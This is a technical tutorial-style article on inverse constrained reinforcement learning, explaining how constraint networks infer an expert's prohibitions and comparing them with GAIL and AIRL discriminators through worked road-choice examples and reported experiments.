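# Learning constraints from demonstrations as adversarial imitation: constraint networks compared with GAIL and AIRL discriminators

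## Imitation with a discriminator, and reinforcement learning under constraints

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods infer what an expert refuses to do from recordings of the expert's behaviour. They take the expert's goal as given and look for prohibitions that explain why the expert did not pursue it by the most rewarding route. Training resembles adversarial imitation learning. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner adjusts its behaviour in response.

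Suppose a driver has two roads to the same town. A designer scores trips by travel time, so the shorter road earns 10 and the longer one 9, yet the driver takes the longer road every day. The scores come from a shortest-path example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024). We can copy the driver without knowing the reason for the detour, but we need to know it to send a robot car across a different map. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) point out that people leave most such reasons unspoken. A driver in a hurry still obeys traffic rules and avoids hitting pedestrians, though nobody writes those conditions into the reward. The paper's cartoon shows a lion on the shorter of two routes. The simulator contains no lion, so the expert's detour is the only evidence that the shorter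 route is off limits, and a learner that trains in the simulator on the reward alone will later walk into the lion.

### Policies, trajectories and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state whose probabilities depend only on $s$ and $a$. This setting is a Markov decision process. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state, and a trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions that results when a policy runs. For any function $f$ of state and action, write

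$$J(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

for its expected total along the trajectories of $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less; work on tasks of fixed length often leaves it out. With $f=r$, this total is the quantity that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. In the driver's case $r$ is the designer's travel-time score, and the ICRL literature calls a reward of this sort nominal, because it describes the task and omits the constraints.

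Much of what follows is easier to state in terms of where a policy goes than in terms of what it does in each state. The occupancy measure

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a|s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t=s\,|\,\pi)$$

counts how often $\pi$ visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. If a learner starts every trip at the fork and picks the shorter road on 70% of trips, its occupancy there is 0.7 for the shorter road and 0.3 for the longer. Some authors, Liu and colleagues among them, multiply by $1-\gamma$ so that the values over an endless run add up to 1.

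The expected total of any function $f$ is a weighted sum, $J(\pi,f)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)f(s,a)$, so expected total reward and expected total cost are both linear in $\rho$. Each valid occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy, and *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses this fact to move between policies and occupancy measures. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure everywhere has therefore copied the expert's policy, and it earns the same expected total reward as the expert under every reward function.

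### Inverse reinforcement learning and the maximum-entropy model

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the expert's trajectories and asks which reward they optimise. The problem has too many answers. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with part of this ambiguity by choosing a definite model of how behaviour follows from reward. Among all distributions over trajectories that agree with the expert's on average, they took the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the one that expresses no preference beyond what the data require. In a deterministic environment it has the form

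$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(r(\tau))}{Z},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(r(\tau))$ over all possible trajectories. Trajectories of equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies the odds by $e$, about 2.7. Where chance also affects the next state, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that multiplies in the transition probabilities; later work replaced it with a version built on the entropy of each action given the past, called causal entropy.

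The model gives the shorter road a probability of 73% and the longer one 27%, so the probability of a driver taking the longer road twenty times running is about four in a trillion. Either the travel-time score is wrong or something else is affecting the choice. This conclusion depends on how close to optimal we assume the driver is. Anwar and colleagues represent this with a coefficient $\beta$ in front of the reward. At $\beta=0$ the driver picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the driver approaches a perfect optimiser, which makes the detour even harder to explain as carelessness.

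Fitting a reward then means maximising the probability of the demonstrations. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the expected counts under the model. If real drivers make fewer hard left turns than the model predicts, the weight on hard left turns goes down. Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS traces covering over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On held-out trips, their model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers choose the fastest route. The gap is modest, but it supports the point of the opening example that travel time alone does not account for what drivers do.

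The method needs the model's expected counts, which come from summing over all paths. This sum is feasible for a road map with some 300,000 road segments, but not for a simulated robot with unknown dynamics. For the robot, each change to the reward requires another round of reinforcement learning to find out how a learner would behave under it.

### GAIL: imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon asked whether the reward was needed at all when the aim is only to act like the expert. They showed that inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward, followed by reinforcement learning on the result, returns a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. One can then aim at the match directly. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), does so with a discriminator $D(s,a)$, a neural network that outputs the probability that a state-action pair came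 from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so $D$ and $1-D$ trade places in their formulas.) The discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

the usual objective for a two-class classifier, with the expert $\pi_E$ as one class and the learner $\pi$ as the other.

In each training iteration, the learner runs its current policy and records trajectories. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises the objective on those trajectories and the expert's. The learner then takes a reinforcement-learning step with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as its reward, which is large where the discriminator assigns a high probability to the expert. Ho and Ermon use an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each step, because the reward estimates are noisy. Many implementations use $\log D$ as the reward instead. It ranks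 single actions the same way but is never positive. The difference matters mainly in tasks where a trajectory can end early, since a learner that receives negative rewards at every step has an incentive to end the trajectory.

For a fixed learner, one can compute the best possible discriminator. At each pair it must maximise $\rho_E\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)$, where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy; setting the derivative to zero gives

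$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

In the fork example, the driver always takes the longer road. When the learner takes it on only 30% of trips, $D^*$ for that road is $1/1.3$, or 0.77, and the reward for choosing it is 1.47. When the learner takes it on 70% of trips, the reward is 0.89. Once the learner takes it every time, $D^*$ is 1/2 and the reward is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The driver's preferences haven't changed, but the reward has shrunk because it measures the gap between learner and driver, which has closed.

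This is why the finished discriminator reveals little about what the expert wanted. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls it unsuitable as a reward because at the optimum it outputs 0.5 for every state and action, which would give a second learner, trained on it from scratch, no basis for preferring one behaviour to another. Strictly, the formula fixes this value only at state-action pairs that the driver or the learner visits. By then neither uses the shorter road, so the data don't determine $D$ there, and the network's output depends on how training happened to go. This is a problem for anyone trying to infer prohibitions, because they need to know about the shorter road.

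Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, and it copied behaviour very well. On most of the simulated-robot tasks, it reached at least 70% of the expert's performance with every amount of data they tried. It matched the expert on a humanoid with many joints, where supervised copying of the expert's actions never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Supervised copying did better on one arm-reaching task. GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

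### AIRL: a discriminator with a reward inside it

Fu and colleagues kept the adversarial training and changed the discriminator's form. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) it is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a|s)}.$$

Only $f$ is a trained network. The term $\pi(a|s)$ is the learner's own action probability, which the algorithm can look up. The learner's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, and because the two logarithms have the same denominator it cancels, leaving

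$$\log D(s,a)-\log(1-D(s,a))=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s).$$

The second term, summed over a trajectory and averaged, is the entropy of the policy. The learner therefore maximises the total of $f$ plus entropy. The optimal policy for this objective is the one the maximum-entropy model predicts for an expert with reward $f$, which is why $f$ can be read as a reward. Fu and colleagues also show that the discriminator's gradient matches the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood once the learner is optimal for the current $f$.

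The discriminator still ends at 1/2, but $f$ retains information about the expert's choices. If $D=1/2$, then $\exp f=\pi$, and since the learner's policy now matches the expert's, $f=\log\pi_E$. Suppose a driver takes the longer road on 95% of trips, so that the logarithms are finite. The trained $f$ is then −0.05 for the longer road and −3.0 for the shorter one, which clearly ranks the longer road higher even though $D$ is 1/2 for both. With a perfect discriminator, $f$ would have had these values at the fork earlier in training too, because dividing out the learner's probability removes the effect of its current policy. After the fork, this correction is incomplete until the learner and expert visit the same states equally often.

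There is a catch in what $f$ describes. The quantity $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the expert's prospects in that state overall, and it depends on where the roads lead as well as on what the driver cares about. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had shown in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward, for any function $\Phi$ of the current state $s$ and the next state $s'$, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so demonstrations from one environment cannot settle which version the expert has. Fu and colleagues respond by splitting the network:

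$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The $h$ terms absorb the part that depends on the environment's layout, which leaves the reward to $g$, a function of the state alone. They prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states meet a mild condition on how they connect. Tests on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions supported this result, while a version whose $g$ could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage instead. Later work on constraints takes up their broader claim that such a reward still works when the environment changes.

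In plain imitation, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL while also producing a readable reward, as long as $f$ could depend on actions. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL 1,359 on a simulated four-legged "ant", while AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643 on a two-legged "half-cheetah". Restricting $g$ to states cut AIRL's half-cheetah score to 892. Limiting what the learned function can express can therefore lower performance on the original task, which matters when the limit is much tighter than this one.

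### Constraints, budgets and the Lagrange multiplier

Neither GAIL nor AIRL has any use for a reward that somebody already knows. Constrained reinforcement learning begins with one. Its standard setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds to the reward a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$, and asks for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le d.$$

Most papers trace the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the book as treating a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The idea applies directly to a car that should be both quick and safe.

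When costs are never negative, a budget of zero is a hard constraint, so the policy may never visit a state-action pair that has a cost. A positive budget is a soft constraint, which limits the average cost but lets individual trips exceed the budget. Suppose the shorter road has a cost of 1. With a budget of 0, the best policy always takes the longer road and earns 9. If the budget is 0.1, it takes the shorter road on one trip in ten and earns 9.1 on average. No fixed choice of road earns that much within the budget, so the best policy under a soft constraint may have to be random.

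The usual way to solve such a problem turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight. The weight is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi\; J(\pi,r)-\lambda\,(J(\pi,c)-d).$$

For any fixed $\lambda$ the inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$, so existing algorithms need almost no change. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, pair it with the update

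$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J(\pi,c)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. The policy has to adapt faster than $\lambda$ does, so that each new weight meets a policy that has caught up with the last one; given that and some further assumptions, Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a policy within budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes $\lambda$ as a price of violation that the algorithm learns.

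In the two-road example, the best policy always takes the shorter road while $\lambda$ is below 1, because that road is still worth more than 9, and never takes it once $\lambda$ is above 1. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, with a budget of 0.1 and $\eta=0.1$, each update adds 0.09 until the twelfth brings $\lambda$ to 1.08 and the policy switches to the longer road. The policy is now under budget, so each update subtracts 0.01. After nine of these, $\lambda$ is 0.99 and the policy switches back. The cycle then repeats, with one policy in every ten taking the shorter road. The average of the policies in the cycle is right, although no single one is, so the constrained algorithm in Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, returns an even mixture of all the policies it passed through. With a hard constraint, the budget is zero and the cost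 can never fall below it, so $\lambda$ rises until the violations stop and then stays constant, without cycling.

A designer can also set the weight by hand and keep it fixed. Tessler and colleagues compared the two approaches on six simulated robots that had to keep average motor torque under 25%. A fixed weight of 0.1 worked for the ant, which used 16.6% torque and earned a reward of 1,012. The same weight left a swimming robot over the limit at 32.8% and reduced the half-cheetah's reward from 2,990 to about zero. With a learned multiplier, the half-cheetah earned 1,547 but used 26.7% torque, and it was one of three robots that ended slightly over the limit. On one walking robot, the fixed weight gave a higher reward and kept torque further below the limit. A learned multiplier therefore saves the designer from searching for a weight for each task, but it does not guarantee that the finished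 policy stays within the limit.

Researchers have studied these swings around the budget ever since. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain one cause in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero when the cost is under budget and the largest permitted value when it is over. Updating the multiplier gradually softens this jump, but the multiplier can still oscillate because the policy changes in response.

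A common remedy is a PID controller, borrowed from control engineering. The plain update adds up past violations, while a PID controller also reacts to the present violation and its trend. This damps the swings but, as *CSPO* (2026) notes, leaves more parameters to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the plain and PID updates as special cases of a broader controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth response that can raise the penalty before the average cost exceeds the budget. On HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent works from first-person images, their method exceeded the mean reward of human players in six of eighteen settings while staying within the cost budget. ICRL methods depend on these methods because they repeat constrained training each time their estimate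 of the constraint changes, and a policy that has not settled gives the next estimate misleading data.

In all of this work, the cost function is given. ICRL instead starts with the driver's trips and the travel-time reward, and trains a constraint network to produce the cost by comparing those trips with the learner's. The network plays the role of the discriminator in GAIL and AIRL, but its output can only lower the learner's return. It can penalize the shorter road but can't reward the longer one, so the known reward has to provide all the incentive to make the trip. What changes, compared with GAIL and AIRL, when the classifier is restricted in this way and the task reward is known from the start?

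## First view: the network classifies what is allowed

People can usually say what they want done, but few could list everything they would object to along the way. Anwar and colleagues base ICRL on this difference. They argue that most reward functions amount to "do this task while not doing these other things". Designers can write the task as a simple reward, such as distance covered or time to the destination, and a program can learn the "other things" from demonstrations by someone who already avoids them. The network that ICRL trains therefore classifies behavior as allowed or forbidden.

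Anwar and colleagues start from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which treats the demonstrator's refusals as hard constraints. Scobee and Sastry argue that a rule against hitting pedestrians is more natural as a prohibition than as a penalty of some chosen size. Their constraints include physical limits as well as rules. For example, a general model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², but the law on a particular road forbids anything above 100 km/h, and a particular engine cannot deliver more than 4 m/s². Recordings of that car on that road stay within both limits, and the method does not distinguish between the legal limit and the physical one.

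### The likelihood of a set of prohibitions

Let $F$ be a set of forbidden state-action pairs. Scobee and Sastry keep the maximum-entropy model of the expert and delete every trajectory that enters $F$:

$$P(\tau\,|\,F)=\frac{\exp(\beta r(\tau))\,\mathbb{1}_F(\tau)}{Z_F}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_F(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory $\tau$ stays out of $F$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z_F$ is the sum of $\exp(\beta r(\tau))$ over all trajectories that stay out of $F$. Inferring the constraint means choosing the $F$ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

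Suppose a driver can take route A, B or C, with rewards 3, 2 and 1, and let $\beta=1$. With no prohibitions, the model gives the routes probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the expert may not use A and chooses B and C in the same proportion as before, with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. Forbidding A in the model then makes each recorded trip 2.99 times as probable, and a set of ten trips nearly 57,000 times as probable. Forbidding B would give the recordings zero probability, since the expert uses B. The best $F$ therefore excludes no demonstration and removes as much as possible of the probability that the unconstrained model gives to other routes.

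Dividing the expert's distribution by the unconstrained one shows what the data reveal:

$$\frac{P(\tau\,|\,F)}{P(\tau)}=\frac{Z}{Z_F}\,\mathbb{1}_F(\tau).$$

The reward cancels in the ratio of the expert's trip probabilities to the unconstrained driver's, leaving only the constraint multiplied by a constant. This is the basic reason a classifier can find prohibitions when the reward is known. In the example, the ratio is 0 on A and 2.99 on both B and C, although the expert takes B almost three times as often as C. The constant is 1/0.335, where 0.335 is the share of unconstrained trips that obey the rule anyway. A discriminator trained to tell the expert's trips from the unconstrained driver's would converge to 0 on A and 0.75 on both B and C, which is the same constraint on a different scale.

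The equality holds for whole trajectories. Single steps are harder to judge, because an unconstrained driver also spends time on the harmless street that leads to A, while the expert rarely does. Comparing visits alone would make that street look forbidden too.

If $F$ may be any set, Scobee and Sastry point out, the likelihood is highest when $F$ forbids everything the expert did not do. They avoid this by building $F$ from a list of simple candidates, each of which bans one state, one action or one feature of the environment. A greedy algorithm adds one candidate at a time. In each round it computes how likely the current model is to violate each candidate ban, and adds the one that removes the most probability without excluding a demonstration. It stops when another ban would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour. After any number of rounds, the chosen bans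 remove at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found real constraints on states, actions and features but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it were allowed, and its absence was no evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, the algorithm matched the demonstrations closely by adding many bans that did not exist. They also fitted the reward to people crossing a floor with no obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of the same floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also inferred three spurious constraints.

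### From a list of candidates to a network

The greedy algorithm needs a finite list and a full model of the environment, and a simulated robot with continuous joint angles offers neither. Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ whose output lies between 0 and 1, and they multiply its outputs along a trajectory, so that $\zeta_\theta(\tau)=\prod_t\zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)$. One forbidden step is enough to bring the product close to zero. The average log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations becomes

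$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\beta r(\tau_i)+\log\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big]-\log Z_\theta,\qquad Z_\theta=\int\exp(\beta r(\tau))\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The reward term does not depend on $\theta$ and drops out of the gradient. For the other part, use $\nabla\zeta=\zeta\,\nabla\log\zeta$:

$$\nabla\log Z_\theta=\int\frac{\exp(\beta r(\tau))\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta}\,\nabla\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

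The fraction is the probability of $\tau$ for a maximum-entropy learner $\pi_\theta$ under the current constraint, so the integral is an average over that learner's trajectories. Hence

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\nabla\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)].$$

The update raises $\log\zeta$ where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. If $\zeta$ starts at the same value on all three routes, the learner initially behaves like the unconstrained driver, and the gradient with respect to $\log\zeta$ is −0.665 on A, +0.486 on B and +0.179 on C. Once $\zeta$ on A has fallen to a tenth of its value on the other routes, the learner takes A on 17% of trips and the gradient on A is −0.166. The gradient is zero when the learner's behaviour matches the expert's.

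Ziebart's original gradient, the expert's feature counts minus the model's, has the same structure. Researchers still start from Ziebart's model when they infer constraints. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the same exponential distribution and the same difference of averages.

### The training loop

Nobody can compute the learner's average exactly for a robot, so ICRL alternates between training a policy and updating the network. In the policy step, the learner maximises

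$$J(\pi,r)+\tfrac1\beta H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,1-\zeta_\theta)\le d,$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the budget, as in the method of Tessler and colleagues. The budget should be zero for a hard constraint, but the output of the network never quite reaches 1, so every step costs a little and no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero. Anwar and colleagues say that they use a very small value instead; their list of settings gives it as 0.0.

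This step produces a somewhat different learner from the derivation's. When $\zeta$ is 0.1 on A and 1 elsewhere, the learner in the derivation's likelihood still takes A on 17% of trips, whereas a learner with a tight budget and a large multiplier stops using A. The two learners agree once every output of $\zeta$ is 0 or 1. The experiments also set the entropy bonus $1/\beta$ to zero, removing the term the maximum-entropy argument needs. The gradient is therefore best read as a well-motivated rule for updating the network, and its practical value has to be judged from the experiments.

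A single comparison with the unconstrained driver was enough for the three routes, but a larger task needs alternation. There, an unconstrained learner spends nearly all its time on the most rewarding forbidden behaviour. It rarely samples other forbidden behaviours, so the network can't learn to prohibit them until the learner has abandoned the first. Alternation shifts the samples to rewarding forbidden behaviours that the current constraint still allows.

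Retraining a policy after every small change to the network would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues update $\zeta$ several times on one batch of trajectories. The batch comes from a policy trained under older parameters $\bar\theta$, and they correct for this with importance weights:

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{\zeta_\theta(s,a)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)}.$$

If an update cuts $\zeta$ on route A from 1 to 0.5, each old sample of A counts half as much, and A's share falls from 0.665 to 0.333. Rescaling the shares to sum to 1 raises those of B and C and gives A 0.498, the correct share for the new learner. Anwar and colleagues omit this rescaling because they assume $Z_\theta$ barely changes between updates, which holds only while the updates are small.

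ICRL uses a stopping rule to limit how far the learner implied by the current constraint network moves from the one that produced the batch. It estimates this change from the importance weights, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in both directions. The KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. When either estimate passes its limit, or after ten updates, ICRL stops updating the network and trains a new policy. The researchers tested ICRL on a simulated half-cheetah without the weights, without the stopping rule and without either, and concluded that it needs both to do well.

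The last component is a regulariser, a term added to the objective to prevent overfitting:

$$R(\theta)=-\delta\sum_\tau|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)|,$$

with the sum running over the expert's and the learner's trajectories and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. It pushes the outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to. It also settles a question of scale. Outputs of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 on the three routes imply exactly the same maximum-entropy learner as 0, 1 and 1, because a common factor on B and C cancels against $Z_\theta$. The likelihood cannot choose between them. The policy step, however, charges the learner $1-\zeta$, and with outputs of 0.5 even perfect behaviour would have a cost.

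Training also weakens the evidence for the constraint. Once the learner abandons A, neither it nor the expert visits A, and no term in the objective keeps $\zeta$ low there. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, call the result constraint forgetting. On a task with an irregular obstacle, ICRL had located most of the forbidden region by iteration 18. By iteration 26, the learner was moving much like the expert, and noisy updates had erased part of the region from the network's estimate. By iteration 30, the learner was breaking the rule again. To prevent this, Peng and Billard store the most clearly forbidden states from each round and keep training on them. AIRL has the same weakness, and Fu and colleagues address it similarly, by mixing in the learner's samples from the previous 20 iterations.

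### Three losses compared

ICRL, GAIL and AIRL all train a network on samples from the expert and the learner. Their differences are easiest to see in the gradients and in the networks' outputs after training.

| Method | Gradient for the network | Learner's objective | Final values on B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\nabla\log D]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log(1-D)]$ | reward $-\log(1-D)$ | $D=0.5$ on both |
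| AIRL | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\nabla f]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla f]$, once the learner is optimal for $f$ | reward $f-\log\pi$ | $f=-0.31$ on B, $-1.31$ on C |
| ICRL | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\nabla\log\zeta]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\zeta]$ | reward $r$, with a limit on total $1-\zeta$ | $\zeta$ equal on both; the regulariser moves it towards 1 |

GAIL's cross-entropy loss gives the classifier a definite target at every state-action pair that the expert or the learner visits. At convergence, that target is 1/2 on B and C. Ho and Ermon show that the best value of this loss measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance that is zero when they coincide.

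ICRL's gradient behaves differently on ground that the expert and learner share. Write each network's output as a sigmoid, the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and look at the derivative with respect to its input at a single pair. It is

$$\rho_E(1-D)-\rho_\pi D\quad\text{for GAIL},\qquad(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)(1-\zeta)\quad\text{for ICRL}.$$

Suppose both drivers take B on 73.1% of trips and the network's output there is 0.9. The GAIL derivative is −0.58, which pushes the output down towards 1/2. The ICRL derivative is zero, so a constraint network can keep a high value on behaviour the expert and learner share. The regulariser raises that value further.

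The derivative is zero only if the learner and the expert take B equally often. If the learner takes B on 80% of trips in one batch, the ICRL derivative turns negative and the network lowers its score for B, even though the expert often uses it. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, object to the loss for this reason. They argue that the learner's samples are unlabelled rather than examples of forbidden behaviour, since even a trajectory that breaks a rule passes through many harmless states. Their method counts a learner's state as forbidden only if it comes from a trajectory with a higher reward than the expert's and lies far from every demonstrated state. It then trains a standard classifier on those states and the demonstrations.

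They compared the methods on a simulated robot arm with hidden speed limits, using 30 demonstrations and eight training runs. The learner trained with their constraint broke the limits on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the learner trained with ICRL's. The constraints differed less in quality. The overlap between predicted and true forbidden regions was 0.87 with their method and 0.77 with ICRL, where 1 is a perfect match. A weakness of their method is that someone must choose how far from the expert's demonstrations counts as forbidden. At a threshold of zero, nearly everything the expert did not visit is forbidden.

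ICRL is much closer to AIRL than to GAIL. Fu and colleagues derive AIRL from the likelihood $\exp(r_\theta(\tau))/Z$ for an unknown reward $r_\theta$. Substituting $r_\theta=\beta r+\log\zeta_\theta$ gives ICRL's likelihood, $\exp(\beta r(\tau))\,\zeta_\theta(\tau)/Z_\theta$. The gradients also match, because $\beta r$ has no trainable part and so $\nabla r_\theta=\nabla\log\zeta_\theta$. The $\log\zeta$ that ICRL learns is what would remain of AIRL's $f$ after subtracting the known reward.

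In the three-route example, AIRL ends with $f=\log\pi_E$, which is −0.313 on B and −1.313 on C and falls without limit on A. Subtracting the rewards of 2 on B and 1 on C gives −2.313 on both, which leaves the logarithm of the constraint plus a constant, $-\log Z_F$. In tasks with many steps, $f$ approaches the advantage, so $f-\beta r$ equals $\log\zeta$ only up to shaping terms that vary from state to state. ICRL also prevents $\log\zeta$ from being positive, while $f-\beta r$ can have either sign.

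The classifier view is still used. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains its constraint to distinguish as sharply as possible between the states a reward-seeking learner visits and those the expert visits.

### When the expert leaves an allowed route unused

So far the expert has used both permitted routes. Suppose instead that every recorded trip follows B. If only A is forbidden, the model gives B a probability of 0.731, so ten such trips have a probability of about 4%. If C is also forbidden, their probability is 1. Forbidding C therefore gives a higher likelihood, and the gap grows with every trip, even though the expert may simply prefer B because it is the better road.

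The strength of this false evidence depends on $\beta$, which sets how consistently the expert is assumed to maximise reward. At $\beta=5$, a driver free to use C would do so on fewer than 1% of trips, so its absence from ten recordings would be only weak evidence that C is prohibited. Someone has to choose $\beta$ in advance, and the inferred prohibitions depend on that choice.

The regulariser is too weak to solve the problem in this example. Suppose the penalty is an average over trajectories, as the other terms are, and the learner takes C with probability $p$. The likelihood pushes $\log\zeta$ on C down with strength $p$, and the regulariser pushes it up with strength $\delta p\,\zeta$. Since both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are below 1, the downward push is stronger. The regulariser therefore only slows the fall in $\zeta$ on C, and it has no effect there once the learner stops taking C. In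 a real task, a small network that changes its output gradually between neighbouring states may protect unused but harmless behaviour better than the penalty.

With few demonstrations, the learned constraint will be too tight. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user control the tightness by choosing a confidence level. At 90%, for example, the algorithm looks for a constraint that has a 90% probability of being at least as strict as the true one. It uses a probability distribution to represent its uncertainty about whether a trajectory is acceptable, and takes a cautious value from the lower end. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level, so if the resulting policy earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more.

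Other researchers include the ambiguity in the definition of the task. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes ICRL as a search for the minimal set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations, since several sets may explain them. Its method instead learns the probability that an action is safe, where safe means that the action lies within the range of the expert's demonstrations. By this definition, C is unsafe if the driver never takes it. Treating C as unsafe is defensible for a cautious robot, but it doesn't identify which roads are closed.

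### The 2021 experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer an expert's constraints on the same task the expert had demonstrated. In LapGridWorld, a learner moves around a rectangular track and earns 3 points each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar. The designer wants it to drive clockwise. Without a constraint that forbids going backwards, the learner steps back and forth at one dollar tile and earns more than the expert, who drives around the track.

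The other two tasks use simulated robots, a half-cheetah whose state has 18 numbers and an ant whose state has 113. Both robots earn reward for distance travelled in any direction, and moving backwards is easier. The hidden rule forbids every position below −3 on the horizontal axis, so a robot that follows it has to travel forwards. Anwar and colleagues recorded one expert trajectory for LapGridWorld, ten for the half-cheetah and 45 for the ant. They trained each method with 5 random seeds on LapGridWorld and 10 on the robots. They measured reward in a version of the environment that ends the episode at the first violation, and counted violations per step separately in the simulator.

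They compared ICRL with two baselines. One was a plain binary classifier trained with cross-entropy to separate expert from learner trajectories. Its output took the place of $\zeta$ in the constrained policy step, with the same multiplier and the same budget. The other baseline, GAIL-Constraint, gives GAIL the benefit of the known reward. It trains a GAIL discriminator and has the learner maximise

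$$\bar r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log D(s,a).$$

The added term is never positive and goes to negative infinity as $D$ approaches zero, so it works as a penalty with no budget or multiplier.

ICRL and GAIL-Constraint performed equally well on all three tasks, and both reached the expert's level. The binary classifier did much worse. The paper's evidence for ICRL over GAIL-Constraint therefore comes from separate tests, in which only ICRL's constraints worked for other robots.

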